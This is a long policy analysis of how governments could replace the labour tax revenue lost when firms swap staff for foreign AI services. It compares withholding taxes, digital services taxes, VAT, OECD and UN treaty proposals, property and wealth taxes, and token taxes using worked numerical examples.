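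Rich countries also have less room to borrow than they once did. Kraemer puts their public debt at almost 110 percent of GDP, up from less than 70 percent at the start of the century. Higher debt makes a loss of revenue to AI harder to bear, though it does not change the size of the loss.

The index estimates how much labor tax a country could lose and how well its budget could cope, but none of the four measures shows where the AI suppliers' profits go. The IMF is concerned that AI-using countries can recover little of the lost tax from those profits. A country can therefore rank low on the index and still struggle to replace the tax it loses.

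The imaginary country has a poorer neighbor, which also has an income of 100 split equally between labor and capital. The neighbor taxes labor at 15 percent and capital at 10 percent, so it collects only 12.50. It has less office work, so AI replaces work that paid 2 in wages, compared with 5 in the imaginary country. The neighbor pays 1.2 of that to foreign suppliers, the same proportion as in the earlier example.

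| Country | Labor tax lost | Capital tax gained | Net loss | Share of revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, with domestic AI suppliers | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 3.2 percent |
| Rich, with foreign AI suppliers | 1.50 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 5.2 percent |
| Poorer, with foreign AI suppliers | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 1.8 percent |

The poorer country loses the smallest share of its revenue, as the index suggests. Yet it recovers only 27 percent of its lost labor tax by taxing profits, while the rich country with its own AI suppliers recovers half. The poorer country loses 0.22, more than double the 0.10 it would lose if it had domestic suppliers, but the loss is small because the country collected little tax from those wages in the first place.

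Rich countries that buy their AI from abroad are in the worst position. Germany and Japan, for example, rely heavily on taxes on work and buy much of their AI from American companies. Both are among the top three countries in the index, and the IMF also considers them among the AI-using countries most at risk, according to InternetUA.

They differ on the United States, which ranks second on the index. That ranking is understandable, since RAND estimates that labor taxes provide about two thirds of federal revenue. But the United States can also tax much of what its AI companies earn abroad. If the rich country with domestic suppliers also received the 3 that the other rich country pays for AI, and all of it were profit, it would collect another 0.45 in tax and its net loss would fall from 0.75 to 0.30. Its score on the index would not change.

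The unnamed institution recognizes the international side of the problem. According to 中财网, its report describes gaps in tax collection at every level of the AI industry, from computing power and data to models and applications. The institution advises governments to apply the global minimum tax and help write the rules for cross-border digital services before considering a tax on robots.

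## How a country can tax AI services supplied from abroad

An AI-using country that cannot tax a foreign supplier's profit can instead tax the fee that local customers pay, the supplier's local sales or the consumption of the service. It can also bar customers from deducting the fee. Governments have tried all four measures, and Hebous and colleagues compare them in their IMF staff paper on cross-border services.

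IMF staff sort the measures by purpose. VAT taxes consumption. Governments use digital services taxes and new definitions of taxable presence to tax income that a company earns in a country where it has no office. They limit deductions to stop multinationals from moving profit abroad through payments within the group. Withholding taxes can serve the last two purposes.

For each measure, the staff ask who ultimately bears the cost, since a supplier may pass the tax on by raising its price. They also consider whether the tax depends on profit or on gross sales, whether it treats domestic and foreign suppliers alike, and whether tax treaties permit it. They conclude that countries should rely more on broad consumption taxes collected where the customer is, and less on narrow taxes on digital companies. But consumption taxes raise little money directly from AI that businesses buy, because most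 businesses get back the VAT on their purchases.

### Withholding taxes on service fees

The accounting firm that replaced $500,000 of staff with a $200,000 foreign AI service left its government $75,000 a year worse off. If the government introduces a 10 percent withholding tax on such fees and the supplier absorbs the tax, the firm still spends $200,000, but sends $180,000 to the supplier and $20,000 to the tax office. The firm's profit and corporate tax stay the same, and the government's net loss falls to $55,000.

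The supplier may refuse to bear the withholding tax. Some contracts have a gross-up clause, which obliges the customer to pay extra so that the supplier receives the full price after tax. With a 10 percent tax, the fee has to rise to $222,222 for the supplier to receive $200,000. The firm then bears the $22,222 in withholding tax, which reduces its savings from AI and lowers its corporate tax by $5,556.

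| | No withholding tax | Supplier bears the tax | Customer bears the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee | $200,000 | $200,000 | $222,222 |
| Supplier receives | $200,000 | $180,000 | $200,000 |
| Withholding tax | none | $20,000 | $22,222 |
| Corporate tax on the firm's saving | $75,000 | $75,000 | $69,444 |
| Government's net loss | $75,000 | $55,000 | $58,333 |

The government's budget looks much the same whether the supplier or the customer bears the tax. But with a gross-up clause, the accounting firm's after-tax profit falls by $16,667, exactly what the government gains, and the foreign supplier contributes nothing. A finance ministry that looked only at withholding tax receipts would think the tax had worked better with the clause, because receipts are $2,222 higher.

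A tax on gross fees can also exceed the supplier's profit. If the supplier spends $185,000 on computing, staff and electricity to provide the service, its profit before tax is $15,000. A 25 percent corporate tax would take $3,750 of that, but the withholding tax takes $20,000 and leaves the supplier with a loss of $5,000.

A withholding tax takes a share of profit equal to the tax rate divided by the profit margin. A 10 percent withholding tax equals twice the company's profit at a 5 percent margin and a fifth of it at a 50 percent margin. It matches a 25 percent corporate tax only at a 40 percent margin. An AI company with high costs and strong competitors therefore has the most reason to raise its price or leave a small market, although it earns the least economic rent.

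The supplier may be able to subtract the withholding tax from the tax it owes at home. If a US supplier made a $100,000 profit on the fee, it would owe $21,000 in federal tax, and a full credit for the $20,000 withheld would reduce that to $1,000. The withholding tax would then move revenue from the US government to the customer's government at no cost to the supplier. If its profit were only $15,000, it would owe $3,150 at home. A credit normally cannot exceed the home tax on the same income, so the supplier would bear the other $16,850. Hebous and colleagues add that home countries may limit or refuse the credit, especially when a tax departs from international norms.

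Companies also buy less from abroad when withholding taxes rise. In *Shaping Services Trade*, Liu, Klemm and Lal (2025) compared service imports between pairs of countries from 2005 to 2021. Each additional percentage point of withholding tax was associated with a drop of about 1 percent in technical service fees and 4 percent in royalties, which are payments for the use of intellectual property.

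The imaginary country pays 3 to foreign AI suppliers and loses 1.20 in revenue. A 10 percent withholding tax would raise 0.30 if nobody changed their behavior and the suppliers bore the full tax. If payments fell by 10 percent, it would raise 0.27, a little under a quarter of the loss. If payments for AI responded as strongly as royalties do, it would raise only about 0.18. Some of the royalties that disappeared were probably shifted profit, which the country might then tax as domestic profit. But the trade data do not separate payments within a multinational from ordinary purchases, so the study cannot show how much of the drop was avoidance rather than lost trade.

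Many tax treaties are a further obstacle because they apply the permanent establishment rule to service fees. The United Nations publishes a model treaty that countries can copy from in negotiations, and its tax committee has added several exceptions to this rule. An article from 2017 allows a tax on fees for technical, managerial and consultancy services. Another, from 2021, covers automated digital services such as cloud computing, with a suggested rate of 3 to 4 percent and an option for the supplier to pay tax on its profit instead. In 2025 the committee agreed on Article 12AA, which covers service fees in general.

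An AI subscription probably fits best under the 2021 article. At the suggested rate, taxing the accounting firm's fee would raise $6,000 to $8,000. But so far countries have adopted only provisions like the 2017 article, and no treaty in force includes either of the newer articles.

Economists disagree about whether Article 12AA would help the countries it is meant for. The International Chamber of Commerce's *Economic impact of Article 12AA*, a report by Oxford Economics, estimates that developing countries would collect $7 billion in withholding tax but lose slightly more than that through reduced trade, investment and growth, for a net loss of about $241 million a year. If the indirect losses were just 4 percent smaller, developing countries would gain money. The Tax Justice Network, which campaigns against tax avoidance, replied that the report exaggerated the economic costs and undervalued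 the protection of revenue.

### Digital services taxes on turnover

A digital services tax applies to the revenue that a large company earns from certain digital services in a country, whether or not it makes a profit. The company pays the tax itself, usually once a year, at a rate of 2 to 5 percent. Governments designed these taxes to fall outside tax treaties. The taxes can also cover payments made entirely outside the country. If a German company pays an Irish company to show advertisements to people in France, France can tax that revenue because the viewers are there, even though no French customer makes a payment from which to withhold tax.

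Most of these taxes would not apply to the accounting firm's subscription. France and the United Kingdom tax online advertising and online marketplaces, Italy and Spain also tax the sale of user data, and Austria taxes only advertising. Türkiye's tax covers some cloud computing, and Nepal charges foreign suppliers 2 percent on all digital services. An AI company could owe tax in most of these countries if it put advertisements next to its answers, but would owe little if its revenue came mainly from subscriptions.

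High thresholds narrow the tax further. The UK tax applies only to groups with at least £500 million in worldwide revenue from the taxed services and more than £25 million from UK users. Only 18 groups paid it for the 2020–21 tax year, and five of them paid about 90 percent of the total.

Unsurprisingly, digital services taxes bring in less than 0.1 percent of total tax revenue in most countries that have them, Hebous and colleagues report. In the imaginary country, that would be about 0.02, compared with its loss of 1.20. Extending a 3 percent tax to all the country's payments for foreign AI would raise another 0.09.

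The argument for taxing turnover is that it raises money now. An opinion article in the Indian newspaper DT Next argues that a minimum tax or a new division of profits would not help governments tax AI companies soon, because many have yet to make a taxable profit. It calls digital services taxes a stopgap until countries agree on something better. This is a fair point about timing, but a company without profit can pay a tax on turnover only by raising prices or losing more money. To address this, the United Kingdom lets companies with low margins calculate their bill differently, which can reduce it to zero.

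Much of the evidence suggests that customers bear a good part of these taxes. Before France introduced its tax, the consultancy Deloitte estimated that consumers would bear about 55 percent of it, businesses using the platforms 40 percent and the large internet companies only 5 percent. Later pricing is broadly consistent with that forecast. Google adds 5 percent to advertising bills in Austria and 2 percent in the United Kingdom, matching the tax rates there. It adds 2 percent in France, where the tax rate is 3 percent. Langenmayr and Muddasani, two economists who studied Amazon's fees in four European countries, found that the taxes raised the fees sellers paid and that sellers passed much of the increase on to shoppers.

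Hebous and colleagues also compared imports of digital and other services before and after countries adopted the tax. Imports of digital services fell relative to the others, as one would expect if they had become more expensive. The staff caution that this comparison does not directly measure who bore the tax.

In theory, the foreign company bears the whole tax if serving one more customer costs it nothing. The price that maximizes its revenue also maximizes 95 percent of that revenue, so a 5 percent tax gives it no reason to charge more and falls entirely on economic rent. AI is less likely to fit this case because every answer uses computing power. If serving a subscriber costs $9.50, a supplier that keeps 95 cents of each dollar needs $10 of sales to cover the cost. The tax therefore works like a cost increase and gives the supplier a reason to raise its price.

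### US trade retaliation

Most of the companies that pay digital services taxes are American, and their trade association, CCIA (2026), calls the taxes discriminatory. On 26 June 2026, President Trump threatened any country that imposed one with an immediate 100 percent tariff on all its goods, which he said would override existing trade agreements (CBS News, *Trump vows immediate 100% tariff if countries levy digital services tax*). By then, about half of the European members of the OECD had proposed, announced or introduced such a tax.

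Earlier US pressure had worked in some places. Canada announced in June 2025 that it would drop its 3 percent digital services tax, one day before the first payments were due, after Trump broke off trade talks over it. By May 2026, nine trading partners had promised in agreements with the United States not to impose digital services taxes that discriminate against American companies. The nine are Malaysia, Indonesia, Bangladesh, Cambodia, Taiwan and four Latin American countries. India abolished its two levies in 2024 and 2025, and Türkiye will halve its rate to 2.5 percent in January 2027. Austria, France, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom have kept their taxes.

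Trump may find it hard to impose a tariff immediately. The Supreme Court struck down his broader tariffs in February 2026, according to the Xinhua report *US to impose new tariffs under Section 301 investigations* (2026). His administration has since turned to Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs only after an investigation finds a country's trade practices unjustifiable, unreasonable or discriminatory. But in July it used this law to impose tariffs of 10 to 12.5 percent on 60 economies, citing labor standards, so a government would be unwise to dismiss the threat.

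Even mild US retaliation could cost more than the tax raises. If the imaginary country earned 3 of its income from exports to the United States and a tariff cut that by a tenth, it would lose 0.30 in income and about 0.07 in tax revenue, while its digital services tax would raise 0.02. A large economy that could threaten American exports in return might decide differently, but a small one that depends on the US market has little reason to risk retaliation for so little money.

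### Taxable presence based on sales or users

A government can also change the definition of a permanent establishment in its own law, so that a foreign company has a taxable presence once its local sales or number of local users passes a set threshold, even if it has no office there. Tax specialists call this significant economic presence. The company files a tax return and pays ordinary corporate tax on its local profit, which avoids taxing a business that makes a loss. India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Slovakia have adopted versions of this rule.

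Tax authorities usually decide how much of a company's profit is local by looking at what the company does, what it owns and what risks it takes in the country. An AI supplier with $50 million in local subscriptions may have no staff or equipment in the country and may manage its contracts from abroad. Even if the tax office establishes that the supplier is taxable, it may find almost no local profit to tax.

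A formula would solve this. If the supplier makes a 20 percent profit on its worldwide sales, the law could treat 20 percent of its local sales, or $10 million, as local profit. A 25 percent tax would then raise $2.5 million. But the government needs reliable figures for the company's worldwide profit, and the supplier's home country may tax the same $10 million.

Some governments avoid these calculations by assuming a profit margin. If the law treats 10 percent of sales as profit and taxes that at 30 percent, every company owes 3 percent of its sales, whatever its actual profit, so the profit tax becomes a tax on turnover. Hebous and colleagues describe Kenya's 2024 tax as working much like this. Nigeria collects through withholding, which removes the need to pursue a foreign company for payment but also taxes gross fees.

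Treaties weaken these rules too. A country can define taxable presence in its own law, but a supplier based in a treaty country can usually rely on the older definition in the treaty. A country with few treaties is freer to apply its own definition, though it still has to collect the tax from a company that may own nothing there.

### The OECD plan to reallocate profits

In 2021, more than 135 countries negotiating through the OECD agreed on a plan, known as Pillar One, to share out some of the profits of the largest multinationals among the countries where their customers are. It covers groups with more than €20 billion in annual revenue and a profit margin above 10 percent. A quarter of the profit above that margin would go to the customers' countries, which could tax it even if the group had no physical presence there.

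An AI company with €100 billion in sales and €30 billion in profit would have €20 billion above the 10 percent margin, and €5 billion of this would be shared out. A country with 1 percent of the company's sales could tax 1 percent of the shared profit, or €50 million. At a 25 percent rate it would collect €12.5 million, equal to 1.25 percent of the company's €1 billion in sales there. A 3 percent digital services tax on those sales would raise €30 million.

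If all the imaginary country's suppliers were this profitable, the country would collect about 0.04 under the plan. The plan would therefore raise less per dollar of AI sales than many existing taxes, which countries would have to abolish in return. An AI developer with a margin below 10 percent would pay nothing. The IMF estimated in 2022 that the plan covers fewer than 100 groups and less than 2 percent of global profits.

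Its advantages are that the tax would depend on profit and that countries would coordinate to avoid taxing the same profit twice. Suppliers would also find it harder to pass on to customers, because a tax on profit above a set margin does not raise the cost of serving another one.

The plan has stalled. It needs enough countries to sign and ratify a multilateral treaty, which Hebous and colleagues consider highly uncertain. The OECD countries did introduce the global minimum tax, the other half of the 2021 agreement, but it does not give AI-using countries a new right to tax foreign suppliers.

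### The UN tax convention talks

Developing countries complained that the OECD's reforms neglected their interests, and African governments led by Nigeria turned to the United Nations. *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained* (Bajpai, 2026) describes the result as an umbrella convention with two protocols, one on taxing cross-border services and one on tax disputes. Negotiators have three years and nine sessions to finish. The sixth session opened in Nairobi on 30 November 2026 and runs until 10 December. The last three are in 2027, and the texts are due at the General Assembly that September.

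The protocol on services matters most for AI. According to a United Nations transcript, a speaker told delegates that physical presence "doesn't work for lots of services cross-border" and that the protocol would add new rules on when a country can tax. The first full draft came out on 20 July. According to ICTD's *The UN Tax Convention draft protocol on cross-border services*, it is a self-standing treaty with 21 articles, modeled largely on existing bilateral treaties but limited to services. This single treaty could spare a country from renegotiating dozens of bilateral ones.

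But the draft leaves questions open. Governments still disagree about whether to tax gross fees, which is simpler for a small tax office, or net profit, which does not penalize companies with low margins. Africa Confidential's *African negotiators claim ground in global tax battle* (2026) reports that they went through the texts line by line in New York in August without settling who gets to tax what or how much authority the OECD should keep. According to Law360's *Nations Defend UN Tax Pact Requiring Treaty Renegotiations*, some also want to require members to renegotiate tax treaties that conflict with the convention.

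One clause in the draft protocol would let a country tax service income that the supplier's home country taxes only lightly. The South Centre (2026), a think tank of developing countries, wants the protocol itself to set the tax rate below which the clause applies. If each pair of countries had to negotiate that rate, a low-tax country that hosts AI subsidiaries could hold out for a very low one.

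More than 100 campaign groups and trade unions that support the talks also object that the protocols rely too heavily on current bilateral treaties and current methods of pricing transactions within a multinational, according to Eurodad's *UN Tax Convention negotiations* (2026). They want a clause ensuring that joining does not commit a country to keeping that system.

The larger problem is the United States, which has said it will reject and oppose the outcome. It was one of eight countries that voted against the terms of the negotiations, along with Australia, Canada, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and the United Kingdom. A protocol binds only the countries that join it, so if the United States stays out, an AI-using country that has a tax treaty with it would still be bound by that treaty when its companies buy directly from an American supplier. A country without such a treaty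 can already tax those payments under its own law.

However, many purchases do not come directly from the United States. Nearly 29 percent of imported digital services in 2023 came through seven jurisdictions, including Ireland, where most of the recorded value of such exports originates elsewhere. If a customer's contract is with an Irish subsidiary, the treaty between the customer's country and Ireland determines what the customer's government can tax. The protocol could therefore raise revenue from American AI companies without US participation if the countries hosting their subsidiaries joined. Those countries have little reason to join, because they would give up some of their own revenue.

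### Limits on deducting payments to foreign affiliates

Suppose an AI developer's local subsidiary sells $50 million of subscriptions and pays its foreign parent $48 million for the right to resell them. It reports a profit of $2 million and owes $500,000 in tax at 25 percent. If the law let it deduct only $40 million of the payment, its taxable profit would be $10 million and its tax $2.5 million.

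This approach often works even where a treaty protects the parent, because the government taxes a domestic company, not the foreign recipient. Australia refuses the deduction for certain payments that very large groups make to affiliates in countries with tax rates below 15 percent. The United States has a minimum tax that reverses part of the benefit of such payments. The Tax Foundation says this tax creates many of the same distortions the US government criticizes abroad.

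The United Kingdom went further in 2015 and charged a higher rate on profits that multinationals had diverted from the country. By the government's count in 2023, the diverted profits tax itself had raised £735 million, while related investigations and company restructurings had brought in another £4.4 billion in corporation tax and £2.7 billion in VAT. Nearly all the revenue came from companies that settled or changed their arrangements. Investigators were also applying the ordinary rules on the prices that companies in a group charge each other, so some of this revenue might have come in without the new tax. The government replaced the tax this year with a charge inside its ordinary corporation tax.

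Most of these rules apply only to payments between affiliates. An AI developer can therefore avoid them by closing its subsidiary and selling directly from abroad to independent companies such as the accounting firm.

A government could refuse the accounting firm's deduction too. This would raise $50,000 on the $200,000 fee, recovering the revenue lost to the deduction, but the accounting firm would bear the cost unless it could negotiate a lower price. Refusing the deduction only for foreign AI might also violate treaty clauses against discrimination. Studies of similar limits on interest deductions find that they can reduce investment when they apply to genuine business costs, and an ordinary AI subscription is such a cost.

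### VAT on services from foreign suppliers

A country can use VAT to tax consumption by its own residents without proving that the supplier has a presence there or working out the supplier's profit. Tax treaties do not restrict VAT. About 170 countries have one, according to Bloomberg Government.

When a business buys the service, the tax office usually applies a reverse charge, which means the customer reports the VAT instead of the supplier. At a 10 percent rate, the accounting firm declares $20,000 of VAT on its $200,000 AI fee. On the same return, it claims a $20,000 credit for VAT on a business purchase, so it pays no net VAT on the fee.

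The AI still contributes to VAT through what the firm sells. If its clients are households that pay $1 million a year before tax, the government collects $100,000 however the firm does the work:

| How the firm does the work | VAT on the AI fee | Firm's credit | VAT on the firm's sales | Total collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own staff | none | none | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| A domestic AI service | $20,000 | –$20,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
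| A foreign AI service | $20,000 | –$20,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |

The best argument for VAT in an AI-using country is that the VAT base depends only on what households buy. When a firm pays a foreign AI supplier $200,000, the corporate tax base shrinks by that amount, but VAT revenue falls only if the firm charges less or its former staff spend less.

Businesses whose own sales are exempt from VAT, commonly banks, schools and public bodies, cannot claim the credit. If a bank bought the same AI service, it would pay the $20,000 in VAT without receiving a credit. Deducting that cost would reduce its corporate tax by $5,000, so the government would gain $15,000. Banks employ many of the office workers whose tasks AI can do, and a government collects VAT on the AI a bank buys but not on the wages it pays. VAT could therefore recover a small part of the wage tax lost in this sector, though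 the bank may pass the cost on to its customers.

The reverse charge is essential because, without it, an exempt bank would pay VAT on domestic AI but not on foreign AI, so the tax system would favor the foreign supplier.

Households cannot reclaim VAT, so the government keeps what they pay on their subscriptions. At a 10% rate, the supplier adds $2 to a $20 monthly plan and sends it to the customer's government. A million subscribers would bring in $24 million a year. Subscribers bear most of the tax if the supplier keeps its pre-tax price unchanged.

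More than 60 countries require foreign suppliers of digital services and cheap imported goods to register and collect the tax, because a tax office can't expect millions of people to declare their own subscriptions. Some also make app stores or other platforms responsible for collecting it. Other countries still have laws that treat a service as supplied where the seller performs it. Under such a law, an answer that a data center in Virginia generates for a customer in Nairobi would escape VAT, so the first step is often to change the law to treat the service as supplied where the customer is.

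Hebous and colleagues estimate that fully effective VAT on digital services could bring in up to about 12 percent of total tax revenue in advanced economies, 7.7 percent in low-income countries and 3.4 percent in emerging markets. These figures are upper limits on new revenue because they include domestic services, many of which countries already tax, and assume that companies deliver digitally everything they could, from insurance to consulting. Revenue from foreign AI alone must be far smaller.

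Customs duties would be a poor substitute. World Trade Organization members had agreed since 1998 not to charge them on electronic transmissions such as software and films, but that agreement lapsed in March 2026. No country has introduced such a duty yet. Duties on digital products that have replaced physical imports could raise an estimated 0.01 to 0.33 percent of government revenue.

Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation told Bloomberg Government that countries should extend VAT to digital services it does not yet cover instead of creating a new tax on AI, which he expects consumers would end up paying. VAT also falls on consumers, by design, and does not tax the supplier's profit. Unlike a digital services tax, it does not build up through the supply chain or favor one kind of supplier. A government that wants foreign AI companies themselves to pay needs a tax they cannot pass on to customers,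 and the measures that come closest, such as the OECD plan, depend on agreement with the countries where those companies are based.

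## Other taxes that could fill the gap, including taxes on AI itself

A government that cannot tax a foreign AI supplier can still tax its own residents and the property within its borders. RAND recommends reforms that raise the demand for labor and replace lost revenue with taxes that do not depend on wages. Such a tax helps an AI-using country only if it keeps raising revenue when income moves from wages to profits, and if the country has the right and the means to collect it.

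### Personal taxes on dividends and capital gains

Personal taxes on dividends and on gains from selling shares bring in more money when profits replace wages, provided the shareholders live in the country.

When the accounting firm replaced $500,000 of staff with a $200,000 foreign AI service, its government lost $75,000 in revenue, even after collecting corporate tax on the $300,000 the firm saved. If the firm pays the remaining $225,000 to a resident owner as dividends, a 20 percent dividend tax raises $45,000 and cuts the shortfall to $30,000. A 33.3 percent dividend tax would eliminate the shortfall.

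The government collects nothing from most of the AI supplier's shareholders, because they live in other countries. It can tax residents who own shares in the supplier, if it knows about their foreign accounts. If a foreign group owns the accounting firm, the $225,000 leaves the country too. The government can then usually charge only a withholding tax on it, which treaties often cap at 5 to 15 percent.

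Owners can also delay the tax by waiting to sell. A 20 percent capital gains tax on a share that has gained $100 raises $20 if the owner sells today. If the owner sells in ten years, the same $20 is worth about $13.50 in today's money at an interest rate of 4 percent. In the United States, no one owes income tax on that gain if the owner dies before selling.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, attribute only about a fifth of US individual income tax revenue to business and investment income. That is roughly a tenth of all federal revenue. To replace a loss of 3.2 percent of total revenue, the loss in the imaginary country when profits stay at home, the US government would have to collect about a third more from such income. Higher profits would provide some of the increase without a change in rates.

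ITEP (2026) lists stronger taxes on wealthy investors as one way Congress could spread the gains from AI. These taxes suit the United States, where many of the owners of AI companies live, better than a country whose residents own few shares in them.

### VAT in place of taxes on wages

The imaginary country loses 1.20 in revenue when its companies pay 3 to foreign AI suppliers. If its households spend 60 a year, each extra percentage point of VAT raises 0.60, so two points replace the loss. The government collects the tax from businesses at home and does not need to know whether their customers live on wages, dividends or a pension.

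Korinek and Lockwood show formally that a constant tax on consumption is equivalent to a tax on wages plus a one-time tax on the wealth people already have. The equivalent rate is:

rate on wages and existing wealth = consumption tax rate ÷ (1 + consumption tax rate)

A 25 percent VAT corresponds to a 20 percent tax on wages. A worker who earns $100 and pays $20 in wage tax can buy $80 of goods. With the VAT instead, she keeps the $100, but the same goods cost her $100. The two taxes differ for someone who lives on inherited shares, because he pays no wage tax but still pays $20 in VAT out of every $100 he spends.

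VAT also leaves the reward for saving unchanged, as long as people expect the rate to stay the same. With a 25 percent VAT, $1,000 buys $800 of goods today. If it is invested at 5 percent, it buys $840 of goods next year, or 5 percent more. A 25 percent tax on the interest would cut the reward for saving to 3.75 percent.

The drawback for an AI-using country is that VAT raises money from profits only where the owners spend them. Shareholders in California do most of their spending there, so the AI-using country's own residents would pay the two extra points of VAT and make up the missing revenue.

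VAT revenue also falls if displaced workers buy less. Suppose the imaginary country already has a VAT of 10 percent. Its displaced workers lose 3.5 in take-home pay and cut their spending by the same amount. Local business owners have 1.7 more after tax and spend 0.5 of it. Total spending drops from 60 to 57, so the government loses another 0.30 in VAT. It now has to replace 1.50 in total, which takes about 2.6 extra points of VAT instead of two.

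Brown told the Bangkok session that AI could make some goods and services much cheaper or free, which would reduce the transactions governments can tax, Bangkokbiznews reports. VAT revenue should fall less than this suggests. A family that replaces a $40 tax adviser with a free chatbot pays $4 less VAT on advice, but it still pays that $4 if it spends the $40 at a restaurant instead. The government loses revenue only if the family saves the money or spends it abroad.

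VAT takes a larger share of income from poorer households because they spend more of what they earn. A household that earns $20,000 and spends all of it would pay $400 for the two extra points, or 2 percent of its income. One that earns $200,000 and spends half would pay $2,000, or 1 percent. If the government sent each household $400, the poorer one would be no worse off, and the government would keep $1,600 of the $2,400 it raised.

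Korinek and Lockwood also suggest taxing the difference between a person's income and net savings, at rates that rise with the amount. A household that earns $200,000 and saves $100,000 would pay tax only on the other $100,000, but at a higher rate than a household that spends little. The tax office would have to track what people put into their savings and what they take out, which would be hard for one that already struggles with an ordinary income tax.

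The United States collects about 25 percent of GDP in taxes at all levels of government. Korinek and Lockwood calculate that raising all of that from a consumption tax would require a rate of about 37.5 percent, since consumption is about two thirds of income. A rate that high would give people more reason to evade the tax or to do work at home, because a consumption tax makes a dishwasher more expensive but not washing up by hand. The economic cost of such distortions tends to grow with the square of the rate, so doubling VAT from 10 to 20 percent roughly quadruples that cost.

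Many countries could improve their existing VAT before raising it. According to Lawder, the *Fiscal Monitor* estimates that limiting exemptions and giving businesses full credit for the VAT they pay on purchases would improve welfare by the equivalent of 0.26 percent of GDP on average, and by up to 0.8 percent. These figures don't measure revenue, which would rise with fewer exemptions but fall with fuller credits.

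Muresianu's Tax Foundation article *When Taxing AI, Don’t Reinvent the Wheel* recommends a shift toward consumption taxes regardless of how AI affects jobs. This advice is useful to a finance ministry that has to decide before it knows how many workers AI will replace.

### Property, wealth and tax collection

Land cannot move abroad, and a government can tax it even if the owner lives in another country. A 1 percent tax on a $1 million plot costs the owner $10,000 a year whether she builds an office there or leaves it empty, so the tax does not discourage building. A 1 percent tax on land and buildings together would rise to $30,000 a year once she built a $2 million office.

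If the imaginary country's land is worth one year of its income, an annual land tax of about 1.2 percent would replace the lost 1.20. But revenue from land responds to AI profits only indirectly. Newly rich owners may bid up house prices, while office buildings may lose value if employers need less space. A clerk who loses her job to AI and owns a house would owe the same tax out of a smaller income, unless the government let her postpone it until she sold the house.

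Korinek and Lockwood favor taxing land and other things in fixed supply, such as radio spectrum, and expect these taxes to become more valuable as labor's share of income falls. They caution that governments find it hard to separate the rents these assets earn from ordinary returns, and that land taxes today can raise only limited revenue. According to TechSpot, IMF staff suggested in 2024 that AI could help modernize tax offices, for example by making it possible to base property taxes on current market values.

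An annual wealth tax applies to everything a person owns, minus debts. Unlike income tax, it raises money from a founder who never sells their shares and receives no dividends from them. At 1 percent, a resident with $100 million in shares would owe $1 million a year.

However, a wealth tax falls most heavily on people with poor returns. At 1 percent, it takes half the income of an investor who earns 2 percent on her savings, but only a twentieth of the income of one who earns 20 percent. If the second investor owns part of a dominant AI company, much of that 20 percent may be economic rent, which economists would rather tax more heavily. Tax offices also struggle to value private companies, and rich residents can move. An AI-using country can tax its residents' shares in foreign AI companies, but not the shares of founders who live in San Francisco.

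In theory, a single unexpected tax on existing wealth would do little harm, since people cannot undo their past saving. This holds only if they believe the government will never repeat the tax. Korinek and Lockwood set the idea aside because of this condition and because critics could call the tax expropriation.

A country can raise more revenue without a new tax by collecting its existing taxes better. The *Fiscal Monitor* associates a stronger tax administration with a revenue gain of 1.7 percentage points of GDP. If the imaginary country gained only half of that, it would still recover about 70 percent of the 1.20 points it loses when its AI suppliers are foreign.

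Employers already withhold tax from wages, so better tax administration would probably raise most of its extra revenue from business profits, rents and undeclared sales. The country would then rely less on taxing wages. Almost any AI-using country can attempt this without a treaty, though training inspectors and building reliable records takes years.

### Proposals to tax AI itself

In the United States, proposals to tax AI multiplied during 2026. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) described plans ranging from an excise on the energy data centers use to a tax on AI tokens, the small pieces of text, often parts of words, that AI models process and generate. In late October, Elena Patel and Aparna Mathur reviewed the proposals and what is at stake in Brookings' *Taxing artificial intelligence* (2026).

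*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options without choosing among them. They cover data centers, chips, data, AI companies and their products, automation, and general taxes such as VAT. Ramzanali argues that AI contributes little to the tax base today because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax, while the tax code subsidizes building data centers.

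The main types differ in what an AI-using country could collect:

| Tax | Revenue as AI replaces workers | Collection in an AI-using country |
|---|---|---|
| Robot tax | Rises with the number of machines | From local employers |
| Layoff tax | Rises during layoffs, then falls | From local employers |
| Compute or chip tax | Rises with computing power | Only from data centers in the country |
| Token tax | Rises with use of AI | From foreign suppliers, if they register as they do for VAT |

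A compute tax is a charge on processing power or on the hardware that provides it. In *Taxing AI to serve public good*, O'Neil (2025) argues for taxing energy, chips or computing time, and points to the 15 percent fee that the United States applied to some sales of AI chips to China. Peru could not collect such a tax on a data center in Virginia, and a US compute tax could even reduce Peru's revenue. If the US tax raised the accounting firm's AI fee from $200,000 to $210,000, the firm would deduct the extra $10,000 from its taxable profit, and its own government would lose $2,500 in tax.

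A token tax is more promising for AI-using countries if it is based on the customer's location. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, want researchers to prioritize this type, a surcharge on AI model use at the point of sale. But US companies would pay much of it, so a country that introduced one might face the same trade threats as it would over a digital services tax.

Greg Casar, a Texas congressman who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, proposed a token tax bill in August. Bill Gates suggested taxing tokens the same month, according to a *NY Times* extract on TaxProf Blog. Casar wants the tax to slow job losses and pay for a jobs program. The money would go to housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

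Andrew Yang, a former presidential candidate, would stop taxing labor and tax AI instead. In *Tax the Bots*, he writes that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has suggested a "token tax" of 3 percent of revenue. For a tax at that rate to replace the $1.8 trillion that US payroll taxes raise, AI sales would have to reach $60 trillion, about twice the size of the US economy.

The imaginary country has the same problem on a smaller scale. It pays 3 to foreign AI suppliers and has lost 1.20 in tax revenue, so it would need a token tax of 40 percent to replace the loss, even if the suppliers absorbed the tax and customers bought as much as before.

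Other charges on AI are meant to address the harm it causes. Faivre and Cen (2026) point out in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that AI development can harm other people, including by putting environmental pressure on local communities. A charge for a data center's pollution or water use therefore makes sense even if AI replaces no workers.

### Equal treatment of workers and machines

Supporters of a robot tax argue that the tax system encourages companies to replace people even when machines are not really cheaper. Income tax and social insurance contributions make up an average of 34.9 percent of the cost of employing someone in the OECD, according to the Windfall Trust. At that rate, an employee who costs her company $100,000 takes home $65,100.

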